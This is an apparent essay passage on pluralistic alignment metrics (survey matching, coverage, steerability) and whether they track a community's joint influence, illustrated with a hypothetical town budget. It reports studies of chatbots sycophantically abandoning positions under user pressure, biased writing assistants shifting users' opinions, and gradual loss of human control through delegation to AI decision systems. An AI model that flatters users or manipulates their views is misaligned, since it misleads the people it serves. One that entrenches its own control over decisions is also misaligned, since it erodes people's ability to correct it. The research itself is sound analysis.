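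Alignment training therefore probably still reduces the match on divisive questions like the town's, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, and these studies predate the leading models of 2026. Developers can also train for the match directly, so the loss isn't inevitable. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that the improvement from such training carries over, imperfectly, to new questions in the same domain. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that this training can't restore an option the survey never offered or correct for people the survey failed to reach.

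### How much the scores move for other reasons

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked the models to answer with a number instead of the words it stood for. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of format could therefore make a model appear to move from one country's opinions to another's. Khan and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer, which may exaggerate the effect, since a small change in probabilities can change which answer is most likely.

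The problem persists in newer work. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku answer as individual respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of the answers, while repeating the same prompt changed only 1% to 3%. On the World Values Survey, reversal changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's. People are sensitive to option order too, but a model's sensitivity need not resemble theirs, so it won't cancel out when researchers compare the model's answers with people's.

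The choice of options can matter even more. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when that was available. The council's survey has a similar weakness, since residents who would rather save the surplus could not say so.

Surveys also age. If bus fares doubled after the council's survey, a chatbot that still matched the results would get a perfect score for reflecting outdated opinions. Old surveys may also be in a model's training data, which would let it reproduce published results from memory. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election partly to reduce this risk.

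Finally, small samples differ from the true distribution by chance. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. For the town the figure is about 0.10, so a chatbot that matched residents perfectly would still appear half as far off as the one that never recommends parks. Likewise, a survey of only 30 southern residents would typically miss the south's real opinions by about 0.10.

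### What a match takes for granted

Someone has to choose the reference population, and statistics can't settle whose opinions a general product like ChatGPT should match, a question Sorensen and colleagues raise. A chatbot that matches the north exactly is 0.4 away from the south, while one that matches the whole town is 0.2 away from each half. Matching also gives popular answers more weight even when they are harmful, although Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers.

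The questions are fixed as well. A bus plan with most of the new routes in the south might satisfy both halves, but the survey didn't offer that option, so proposing it wouldn't improve a chatbot's score. The score also doesn't account for why people hold their opinions. If residents came to want buses because a chatbot kept recommending them, the distance between its answers and theirs would shrink even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

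If the researchers sampled the model's own answers, a good match is evidence that those answers had roughly the same proportions as one population's answers to a specific set of questions, asked in one format and at one time. If they asked the model for percentages, a good match is evidence that it can estimate those proportions. Either result supports a claim about north and south only if the researchers scored each half separately. The match would be equally good whether or not the council had read the survey.

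## What do steerability scores measure, and who does the steering?

A chatbot that matches the town's opinions perfectly will recommend a tax cut in only 30% of its replies, so it is little use to a southern resident who wants help arguing for one. She needs a chatbot that adopts her perspective when she asks it to. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism, and the perspective can be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group of people.

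### How a steerability test runs

Researchers describe a perspective in the prompt or show the model example answers from people who hold it. They then ask the model questions and compare its answers with ones they have reason to think fit the perspective. The score is usually accuracy, the share of answers that match.

A good test also records what the model does when nobody steers it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, sets out to test each model first without a persona and then as a left-libertarian, right-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-authoritarian and centrist. Some prompts contain only the persona's label, while others explain its economic and social principles. Comparing the responses to these two kinds of prompt helps show whether a model is applying a position or reacting to a keyword.

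VITAL, the health benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, has 15,340 steerability questions. Most describe a situation, such as refusing a vaccine, and name a value that the answer should reflect. The rest are survey questions that the model has to answer as a member of a demographic group. Among the eight models with alignment training, Qwen2.5-14B was the most accurate on values, at 72%, but it got only 50% on the survey questions. Applying a named value seems to be a different skill from knowing how a group would answer. The questions have 2.29 options on average, so random guessing would get at least 44% right overall, and the three Llama 2 models scored lower than that.

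These are old models (the one labelled ChatGPT is GPT-3.5), but one comparison is still informative. Alignment training raised all eight models' accuracy on the survey questions but generally worsened their match with whole populations. Training a model to follow instructions could plausibly have both effects.

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can adopt the outlook of an online community. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. GPT-4o read comments from each pair and wrote multiple-choice questions, along with the answer each community would give. Before each question, the model under test saw 12 examples of answers in the community's style. The best of 13 models reached about 65% accuracy, compared with 81% for people who knew Reddit.

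That gap may be misleading, because the people chose between two options, while the question printed in the paper has at least three. The people mostly agreed with GPT-4o's answers, but a model can still score lower for interpreting a community differently than GPT-4o does.

### Movement and fidelity

A model can change its answers a great deal in response to a request without representing anyone better. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes a simple check, which compares the model with the group before and after conditioning (telling the model whose perspective to adopt):

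gain = distance from the group before conditioning − distance from the group after conditioning

Suppose a chatbot's default recommendations match the whole town's 50/30/20 split. The total variation distance between that split and the north's 70/20/10 is 0.2. The table shows what might happen when someone asks the chatbot to answer as a northerner.

| Answers as a northerner (buses / tax cut / parks) | Movement from default | Distance from the north | Gain | Accuracy if the correct answer is "buses" |
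|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% / 25% / 15% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 90% |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 100% |

The chatbot that answers 90/10/0 moved by 0.4 but got no closer to the north's opinions, because it went from underestimating northern support for buses to overestimating it by the same amount. The last column shows that exaggeration can raise accuracy. If the benchmark lists one correct answer for each group, as STEER-BENCH does, a chatbot that reproduces the north's opinions exactly scores 70%, while one that treats every northerner as a bus supporter scores 100%.

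Whether this is a mistake depends on the request. If someone asks for the case for buses, the model should give it every time, and accuracy is a sensible score. But someone who asks what northerners think should also hear about the 30% who want something else. Sorensen and colleagues accept that different perspectives need different measures, and warn that broad perspectives invite stereotyping. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which naming a demographic group in the prompt had limited success in moving models toward that group's opinions. The answers missed disagreement within the group and often relied on stereotypes.

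A positive gain on one question isn't enough either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking that the gain remains after rewording, and that answers don't change on questions where the groups agree. If both halves of town want the library open on Sundays, asking for a northerner's view shouldn't change the answer. Some new tests aren't designed to check the effect of rewording. *NepPlural* (2026), for example, has three recent models answer questions about migration as six Nepali personas, but uses only one wording for each persona.

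Steering can also have side effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that training a model to match a group's opinions increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The pattern differed between groups, so a single average hid the changes. A chatbot that represents the north well might also be quicker to tell a resident she is right.

### Setting the weights between objectives

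A user may want to set a balance between objectives instead of choosing one perspective. Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark for this trade-off steerable. The user gives each objective a weight, and the value of an answer is the weighted sum of how well it does on each:

f = w₁ × o₁ + w₂ × o₂ + …

The researchers try many sets of weights, steer the model toward each set in turn, and add up the values it achieves.

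Suppose residents ask a chatbot to draft a spending plan and tell it how much weight to give better transport and lower household bills. A bus-heavy plan scores 0.9 on transport and 0.2 on bills, while a tax-cut plan scores 0.3 and 0.8. The bus plan is worth 0.69 to a resident who puts 70% of the weight on transport, and the tax plan is worth 0.65 to one who puts 70% on bills. A chatbot that gives each resident the higher-scoring plan for their weights totals 1.34 across the two residents, while one that always drafts the bus plan totals 1.10.

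However, a chatbot that gives everyone the same plan could beat both if that plan scored 0.75 on each objective. Its total would be 1.5, even though the weights had no effect on what it wrote. The total therefore combines steerability with general quality, and researchers need to report separately how much the answers changed with the weights. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge the philosophical objection that some values can't be traded off against one another at all. Even users who accept such trade-offs can only weight the objectives somebody else chose.

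### Steering that works better in one direction

An average can also hide that a model follows some requests more readily than others. Suppose a chatbot chooses buses and a tax cut equally often by default. It picks buses 80% of the time when a resident asks it to favour them, but picks the tax cut only 60% of the time when asked to favour that. The average of 70% doesn't show that the chatbot is less responsive to supporters of the tax cut.

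Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, looked for this pattern in five families of models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model a choice between two options, first on its own, then with a cue in favour of one option, then with the matching cue for the other. A cue might say that the user preferred an option or that a survey had favoured it. They measured the effect of a cue in log-odds:

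steerability toward an option = ln(odds of choosing it with the cue) − ln(odds without the cue)

For the chatbot above, this is ln(4) − ln(1) = 1.39 toward buses and ln(1.5) − ln(1) = 0.41 toward the tax cut, a difference of 0.98.

The choices came from three benchmarks: decisions about which group of people to save, questions about social stereotypes, and everyday moral dilemmas. Cues shifted the models' choices by 15, 18 and 12 percentage points respectively, while repeating a test without a cue changed the results by no more than 2.5 points on average. Blandfort and colleagues then looked at cases where the model initially had no detectable preference. Cues worked significantly better in one direction in 44% of these cases on the first benchmark, 39% on the second and 9% on the third. Correcting for the large number of statistical tests lowered these figures to 43%, 29% and 3%. On the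 first benchmark, about 18% of the significant effects were in the opposite direction to the cue.

These results show that a model that is neutral by default may not respond equally to opposite cues. They are less direct evidence about steerable pluralism, because most of the cues were social pressure, which a model may have good reason to resist, and not requests to represent a perspective. Blandfort and colleagues also point out that asymmetry can be desirable. For example, on questions linking bad traits to poverty, the models leaned toward the stereotype but were easier to push away from it than toward it.

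Training can produce the imbalance. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three models toward one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. They counted a question as steerable only if the model could follow both sides on request. As training went on, the favoured side came to dominate the models' default answers, and the models became worse at following the opposing side even when the prompt told them to. The same happened on topics left out of the training.

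The models seldom refused such requests. In most failures, they could no longer identify the opposing side's answer. Further training on that task alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly left the default answers unchanged. A developer could therefore give a model a strong default and still let users depart from it. Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided training, which is simpler than what developers do with commercial models, so the experiment shows that this loss can happen but not how common it is.

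### Who holds the control

Chen and colleagues define steerability as a model's ability to adapt to guidance from "users or developers". For a town, it matters a good deal which of them gives the guidance. At least three parties can steer a chatbot.

| Who | What they control | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|
| User | Requests in a conversation | A southern resident asks for the best case for a tax cut |
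| Deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to the public | System instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts | The council tells the chatbot to promote its bus plan |
| Developer | How the model is trained and which perspectives it may adopt | The company trains the model not to argue about taxes |

A benchmark's accuracy figure doesn't show who did the steering. In VITAL, the researchers write the request and send it to the model themselves. Chen and colleagues count two methods as steering. They give some models examples in the prompt, which a user could supply, and retrain others, which the user of an ordinary chatbot can't do.

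The difference could be large. Suppose researchers ask the town's chatbot to answer as a southerner and it gives the southern distribution of 30% buses, 40% tax cut and 30% parks. Its default was 0.2 away, so the gain is 0.2. The council then deploys the same model with instructions to promote buses, and the same request now produces 80% buses, 10% tax cut and 10% parks. That is 0.5 away from the south, so the gain is −0.3. The published score would still come from the first test. The model may even have followed the council's instructions so closely because it is highly steerable.

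Researchers could find out who can steer by repeating each request under different system instructions and reporting how often the user's request prevails. They would also need to watch people use the chatbot. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that comparing fixed answers can't establish whether users can discover other views, steer a system predictably or correct its mistaken assumptions about them.

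Users don't always have a strong claim to the final say. Sorensen and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide which perspectives are acceptable, since a model that adopted any perspective would also write hate speech on request. But whoever decides has power over every user. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that developers choose the data, training objectives and tests, while most users have little control over the design. They also point out that these systems affect people who never use them, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with one.

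### A faithful assistant for every resident

Suppose the council and the developer don't interfere, and every resident has a personal assistant that represents them perfectly. Half of the assistants argue for buses, 30% for the tax cut and 20% for parks. Steerability is almost as high as possible, but the town still hasn't decided how to spend its single surplus.

The town needs a decision rule to turn individual wishes into a decision, and faithful assistants don't supply one. The same problem arises in the benchmarks Sorensen and colleagues describe that use a jury of raters, because somebody has to choose a welfare function, a formula that combines the jurors' ratings into one. Suppose each assistant accurately reports that its resident values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.2 and their last at 0. As before, supporters of buses and of the tax cut put parks second, and park supporters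 split evenly between buses and the tax cut for their second choice.

| | Buses | Tax cut | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value to residents | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Value to the worst-off residents | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The result is buses if the rule is to maximise the average, but parks if it is to do the best for the worst-off. The assistants' reports are the same in both cases, so making the assistants more faithful wouldn't determine which rule to use. Both rules also assume that one resident's 0.2 is comparable with another's, which is debatable. The residents have a joint say only if they can influence the choice of rule and the council acts on the result.

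The assistants might also leave the residents' aims unchanged, since a southern resident whose assistant perfects her case for a tax cut may never hear why her neighbour needs a bus. Assistants could help people find compromises, but a steerability test doesn't check for this because it scores each perspective separately. Steering a model changes the answer one person receives, but when a society steers itself, its members change what happens to all of them, including those who asked for something else.

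A high steerability score is evidence that, when a prompt or extra training specified a perspective, the model usually gave the answers that the benchmark's creators associated with it. The score is evidence that the model represents a group faithfully only if those answers reflect what the group's members think. Steering helped only if it brought the model closer to those answers than it was by default. If the researchers tested the model without a deployer's instructions, the score describes what someone can get the model to do with direct access, which the town's residents may not have.

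## Would any of these scores fall if people lost their joint influence?

Even if every resident had a perfectly faithful assistant, the town would still need a way to decide how to spend its surplus, such as a vote, an official or an automated system. Residents' influence depends largely on which of these the town uses, but the scores for coverage, matching and steerability don't take that into account.

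Each of these scores compares a model's outputs with some human reference, such as people's ratings, a survey or a list of answers that fit a perspective. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that a claim of pluralism must state what the model should do with disagreement and whose preferences define success. It doesn't ask what happens to those preferences afterward. In symbols:

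score = f(model's outputs, human reference)

outcome = D(people's wishes, other inputs)

D is the decision rule. People have influence to the extent that a change in their wishes would change the outcome, and this depends on D. Since D doesn't appear in the first formula, two societies with the same model and the same opinions get the same score, even if their decision rules differ.

Benchmarks that use a jury of raters look like an exception, because they include a welfare function. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this family, in which j is a juror's rating:

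w = (average of j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, w is the plain average. As α grows, the worst-off jurors count for more. With the values the residents' assistants reported, buses win if α is below about 0.47 and parks win if it is higher. These benchmarks therefore do contain a decision rule, and changing it changes the result. But their creators chose it to rank a model's answers, so α would stay the same even if the council stopped counting votes.

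### Two towns with the same chatbot

Suppose Alder and Birch are two copies of the town, so in each, 50% of people want buses, 30% want the tax cut and 20% want parks. Both use the same chatbot, whose recommendations match those shares exactly. Alder's council funds whatever the largest group wants. Birch has handed its budget to an automated system that always funds buses. In the first year, both towns buy buses.

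Opinion then shifts to 30% for buses, 50% for the tax cut and 20% for parks. Alder switches to the tax cut, and Birch buys buses again. In both towns, the distance between the chatbot's answers and public opinion is now ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, and it stays there until the developer refits the chatbot to a new survey.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome before the shift | Buses | Buses |
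| Outcome after the shift | Tax cut | Buses |
| Residents who get their first choice after the shift | 50% | 30% |
| Chatbot's distance from opinion before the shift | 0 | 0 |
| Distance after the shift | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance after refitting | 0 | 0 |

The distance rose for a while only because opinion had moved, and it rose just as much in the town where residents got their way. Coverage and steerability can't distinguish the towns either, because the chatbot gives the same answers to people with the same opinions. Anyone who took the perfect match as a sign that Birch was governing itself would be falsely reassured.

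Birch's residents lost their influence earlier, when the town adopted the automated system. Nobody's opinion changed that day, and buses would have won anyway, so none of the scores could have reflected the loss.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* points out that a system that mirrors each user's view will reproduce the whole distribution of views. A sycophantic chatbot would therefore match Birch's residents as their views shifted to 30/50/20, without being refitted. It would tell the half who wanted a tax cut that they were right, while the town went on buying buses.

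Adding questions about influence to the survey wouldn't help either. Suppose 80% of residents in Birch say that the town ignores them, compared with 20% in Alder. A developer could fit a model to each town's answers perfectly. Both models would then get the same score, because the score measures only the distance between a model's answers and the survey results.

### Low scores where influence is high

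Now suppose Alder's residents vote to put a chatbot on the council's website. It must explain the plan that won the last vote and may not argue for any other, because residents want official information to describe what the town is doing. A majority can repeal these rules at any monthly meeting.

If the current plan is the tax cut, this chatbot covers one option out of three. Its distance from opinion is ½ × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.5, and nobody can steer it toward buses or parks. It does badly on all three kinds of pluralism, although the residents wrote its rules and can change them. Its poor scores would therefore wrongly suggest that the residents had lost their joint influence.

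*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* accepts that a narrow range of answers can be appropriate when the population strongly agrees. Alder's residents disagree about the surplus, but they have agreed on what an official chatbot should do. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly describes a model's constitution (the written principles that guide its behaviour) as legitimate when the wider community, not just a small engineering team, has validated it. Leibo and colleagues note that many people can contribute to a process that produces a single compromise, and suggest that the legitimacy of the procedure may matter more for social stability than gathering preferences does.

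This example assumes that residents can hear the case for buses somewhere else. If the official chatbot were their main source of information, few might think of repealing its rules, and its low coverage would be a problem.

### A better match as opinions drift

The match also improves when opinion drifts toward a chatbot's own recommendations, and the effect can be large. Suppose a chatbot recommends buses 80% of the time and the other two options 10% each. Residents start at 50/30/20, so the distance is 0.3. If opinion moves a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's recommendations every year, then:

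next year's opinion = 0.8 × this year's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's recommendations

distance after t years = 0.8^t × 0.3

After three years, about 65% of residents want buses, 20% want the tax cut and 15% want parks. The distance has fallen by about half, to 0.15. Experiments are needed to measure how far models really move opinions.

Some of this drift might be harmless, for example if the chatbot told residents something true about the buses that they hadn't known. But the score would improve by the same amount if it had misled them. In Birch, the drift would also raise the share of residents who got their first choice, so the automated system would look more responsive every year even though it never took their preferences into account.

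### Outcome pluralism and procedural pluralism

Defenders of the metrics can reply that nobody claimed the metrics measure influence. This is largely fair. Sorensen and colleagues say they aren't trying to settle whom or what developers should align models to. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* objects only to treating the metrics as sufficient, not to using them for what they measure.

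The reply defends the metrics, but not every conclusion people might draw from them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "dynamic artificial democracy", proposes a cheaper way to keep a model up to date as a population's values change, using a jury, a set of questions and a voting rule. A system like this could do the refitting in Alder and Birch, and would work equally well in both. The paper warns that if developers make these choices without enough transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

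In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes two kinds of pluralism that could be confused. Outcome pluralism concerns what a system produces: its answers, the perspectives it can adopt and the opinions it matches. Procedural pluralism concerns who has authority over how the problem is framed, which categories and evidence are used, how judgments are combined, and any later revision or appeal. Mushkani concludes that researchers must evaluate the two separately, because a system can have outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism.

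One of his cases is a two-year project on images of public spaces, which involved 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The developers then used majority voting to combine judgments on several criteria into a single preference for each pair of images. In tests, people favoured the new model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that an image was safer but less comfortable, or that the picture didn't show enough to judge, and a single preference can't record which. The outcome improved, but it is still partly unclear what authority the participants had over the model's later use and revision.

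This case illustrates the distinction but doesn't test it. All three of Mushkani's cases come from his own earlier work on urban images, and he says that nobody has yet validated his proposed audit of whether participants have power or only a voice. But the distinction doesn't depend on these cases, and others draw similar distinctions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports from research on human-computer interaction that participation doesn't ensure legitimacy unless it comes with shared power, resources and institutional commitments.

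Procedural pluralism is also narrower than it may sound, because it matters which system people have authority over. Birch's residents could control every category, training method and revision of their chatbot and still get buses every year. To change that, they would need the same authority over the automated budget system.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators score a model's process as well as its outcome, and that unresolved conflicts go to accountable governance. They tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses fully met their standard for handling these problems. But "process" here means what the model does in a conversation, such as asking for missing information or recognising a disagreement, so a chatbot would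 get the same process score in Alder as in Birch.

Leibo and colleagues also challenge the focus on representation. They prefer many AI systems, controlled by different communities, to one model that represents everybody. They argue that if people can choose a system that suits them, it matters much less how well any single model represents diverse views. This is persuasive for personal assistants and online communities, which people can leave. But if Birch's residents all switched chatbots, they would still share one surplus and one budget system.

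### Could a falling score still be a warning?

Alder and Birch show that a score can stay the same when people lose influence, but not that it usually does. In practice, a worse score and a loss of influence might have a common cause. A government that no longer needed its citizens might stop paying to keep its chatbot up to date, so the distance between the chatbot's answers and public opinion would grow whenever opinion moved. It might also tell the chatbot to promote official plans, making it harder for users to steer. Either could happen before people lost their say over anything more important.

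To test this, researchers would have to follow many places for several years and measure influence separately from the scores. A fall in a score would have to predict a later fall in influence, after allowing for changes in opinion, the model and the test format. Scores might even rise as influence falls, because a model's answers match people's opinions more closely when the model pulls those opinions toward its own defaults.

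Even a real correlation between falling scores and lost influence could be of little practical use. Suppose 20 towns out of 1,000 lose influence, and the score falls beforehand in 16 of them. It also falls in a fifth of the other 980 towns, perhaps because opinion there moved faster than developers could refit their models. That makes 196 false alarms, so only 16 of the 212 warnings, or about 8%, would be right.

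No study seems to have tested whether a pluralism score predicts later influence. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research into early-warning indicators. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in policymaking and the security services, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. None of these measures how well a model represents opinion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that forecasting methods or long-term studies might detect gradual disempowerment before its worst effects, but only as researchers define the concept more clearly. Until someone collects such evidence, a falling score is a reason to find out why it fell.

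### When the model makes the decision

A stronger objection is that a model may do more than give advice. Suppose Birch replaces its automated system with a language model that reads the survey each year and chooses how to spend the surplus. The model is now part of the decision rule, so its outputs affect what happens to the residents, and it starts to matter how faithfully the model represents them.

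A model that matched opinion would in effect pick one resident at random and do what that person wanted, choosing buses with a probability of 50%, the tax cut with 30% and parks with 20%. If opinion shifted to 30/50/20 and the model still matched it, the chance of a tax cut would rise from 30% to 50%. Residents would have real influence, although they might not want to leave the budget to chance.

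The other kinds of pluralism could matter too. If residents told the model to fund whatever the largest group wanted, steerability would determine whether it obeyed. If the model only drafted a list of options for the council, coverage would matter, because councillors are unlikely to fund an option that the draft omits. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that faithfully advocate for people's interests, though they doubt that making it easier for people to influence institutions would be enough.

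However, most of the existing benchmarks test survey answers, and a model that answers questions about budgets well might still allocate money badly. Sorensen and colleagues think their definitions extend to actions, so researchers could score decisions instead. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, did something close to this. They used an organisation's past decisions to estimate how much weight it gave to each feature of a case. They then had language models decide the same cases, estimated the models' weights, and compared the two sets:

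cosine similarity = (organisation's weights · model's weights) ÷ (length of the first × length of the second)

The result is 1 if the relative weights are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they are opposed. Weller and Barkett first used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. Ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84, and those with weights closer to the court's tended to reach its verdict more often.

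In a second test, on German consumer credit, accuracy was much less informative. Five models agreed with the historical decisions in 44% to 54% of cases, which is about as good as guessing. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points. None of these models was good enough to make the decisions, but an applicant's chance of approval would still depend heavily on which one the bank used.

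This method could distinguish Alder from Birch if residents' support were one of the features. Suppose the other feature is whether an option is to buy buses. Alder's council then puts all its weight on support, (1, 0), and Birch's original system puts all its weight on buses, (0, 1), so their similarity is 0 even in a year when both towns buy buses.

But researchers have to estimate the weights from decisions. If buses had been the most popular option every year, nobody could tell from the records whether a town was following its residents or buying buses regardless of what they wanted. Researchers would need cases in which the residents wanted something else. They couldn't just ask the model for its reasons, because earlier research that Weller and Barkett cite found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what determines its answer.

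Fidelity is also only as good as the policy the model follows. A model that perfectly reproduced Birch's past decisions would keep buying buses. In the credit data, the historical policy gave about as much weight to an applicant's sex and marital status as to their housing or length of employment. The models gave sex and marital status less weight and were hard to shift toward the historical weighting, so their low fidelity was partly welcome. Residents have a joint say only if they can choose which policy a model follows.

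People must also be able to take back control of the decision. Suppose Birch's new model funds whatever the largest group wants, just as Alder's council does, but residents cannot replace the model or change its instructions. Tests of its decisions would find no difference between the towns. A difference would appear if the model started going wrong, or if residents wanted another rule, such as letting the north and south take turns.

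*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how people could reach this position by reasonable steps. They hand decisions to automated systems that seem more capable or reliable, and together these handovers weaken the institutions through which people could challenge decisions or revise objectives. Chin and colleagues similarly describe humanity losing control gradually, through many local and often rational delegations. Birch's residents could have a good reason for each delegation, and the model could pass a fidelity test after each one.

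## Do varied outputs help people steer together, even if the scores do not measure it?

Varied advice from a chatbot could help a town's residents govern themselves, even if the chatbot only advises and doesn't decide how the town spends its surplus. For this, the chatbot has to present more views, and residents have to come across them in their own conversations. The views have to help residents reason, or at least stop the chatbot from pushing everyone toward the same view. Residents then have to turn their separate opinions into shared aims, and the council has to act on those aims. A developer controls only what the chatbot presents. Researchers have studied most of the later steps, but usually one at a time, and often with systems not designed to be pluralistic.

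### Whether disagreement survives a conversation

Developers can train a model to cover more views, as Fu and colleagues did, but users may never see them. Mundada and colleagues found that models left out opposing opinions once a prompt revealed what the user believed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* proposes a way to measure what happens next, when the user insists on agreement without offering a new argument. Its Pluralistic Repair Score is an average over a model's replies to such pressure:

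score = average of S × G × R

S is 1 if the reply describes a view as partial or mentions limits to the model's knowledge. G is 1 if the reply includes an opposing view or contrary evidence. R is 1 if the model keeps its position and justifies it, or changes it because of a new reason. R is 0 if the model simply gives in, and 0.5 for a mixture.

Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that the council should obviously cut taxes. The chatbot mentions neighbours who can't drive and need buses, and she tells it to stop hedging and agree. It scores 0 if it agrees and no longer mentions the neighbours, and 1 if it says that lower taxes are one reasonable priority, repeats the case for buses and explains why that still matters.

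The researchers wrote 198 exchanges of this kind, on subjects such as health, money and civic life, and three independent annotators coded the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted toward the user's view in 73% of the exchanges. GPT-4o, which they tested on 100, did so in 81%. The annotators judged only 18% of Claude's changes of position to be principled. Neither model is current, and the exchanges were a stress test, so the figures don't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

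The average scores, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o, are less reliable than the rates of agreement, which don't depend on the scoring formula. Any reply with S = 0 scores 0, and only 11.6% of Claude's replies to pressure had S = 1, so Claude's average shouldn't exceed 0.116 unless the researchers left some exchanges out.

The paper acknowledges that the score doesn't measure whether a reply covers every view or is correct, how people behave in natural conversations, or whether the annotators' idea of a good reason has democratic support. A high score therefore shows only that disagreement stayed visible, which residents need in order to learn from it.

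### What assistants do to people's opinions

Several experiments show that a one-sided assistant can change what people think. In one, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote unaided. They were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

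*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant suggested ways to complete participants' sentences, and in a later survey their attitudes had moved toward its position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after writing didn't prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had more effect than giving people arguments to read.

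*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When an opinionated assistant suggests text, writers evaluate and elaborate on its suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas.

This is good evidence that people lose some independence when an assistant is biased. It is weaker evidence that a pluralistic assistant would protect them, because the reported comparisons are with writing unaided or reading prepared arguments. An assistant that suggested arguments for buses, the tax cut and parks in turn might well cause less of a shift. But a resident choosing among its suggestions might still react to the list instead of recalling her own reasons.

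An independent opinion is also hard to define. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form preferences partly through using tools, talking to others and even answering surveys. They conclude that developers should govern how AI influences preferences, and one of their criteria is whether people would endorse the changes on reflection. An experiment would therefore have to record why opinions changed as well as how much.

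Residents also learn about one another's opinions through text that AI helped write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others judge the writers without knowing which paragraphs were written with AI. In the main study, writers could edit the AI's paragraph to reflect their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

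Readers rated the same people as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they wrote with AI. The AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics that readers judged. Most writers said they wouldn't want to appear more extreme, but warning them about this did not reliably change how often they edited or chose the AI's version. Röttger and colleagues reduced the unwanted distortions by training reward models to select different text, but writers found the results less acceptable.

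The study measured how people came across, not whether their opinions changed. Still, if north and south exchanged AI-assisted letters about the surplus, each might think the other slightly more stubborn than it was. A pluralistic chatbot wouldn't necessarily correct this, since each letter is supposed to express only its author's view.

### Feedback between models and opinion

Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and the models then influence what people write and prefer next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench beliefs until the alternatives disappear. In the paper's mathematical model, users privately gather evidence about some quantity, such as how many passengers a new bus route would carry. A chatbot combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each user treats this as independent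 evidence, although it partly reflects what they told the chatbot earlier, so they count their own opinion twice. The chatbot learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

Whether users end up at the truth depends on a threshold:

number of users × a × b > 1

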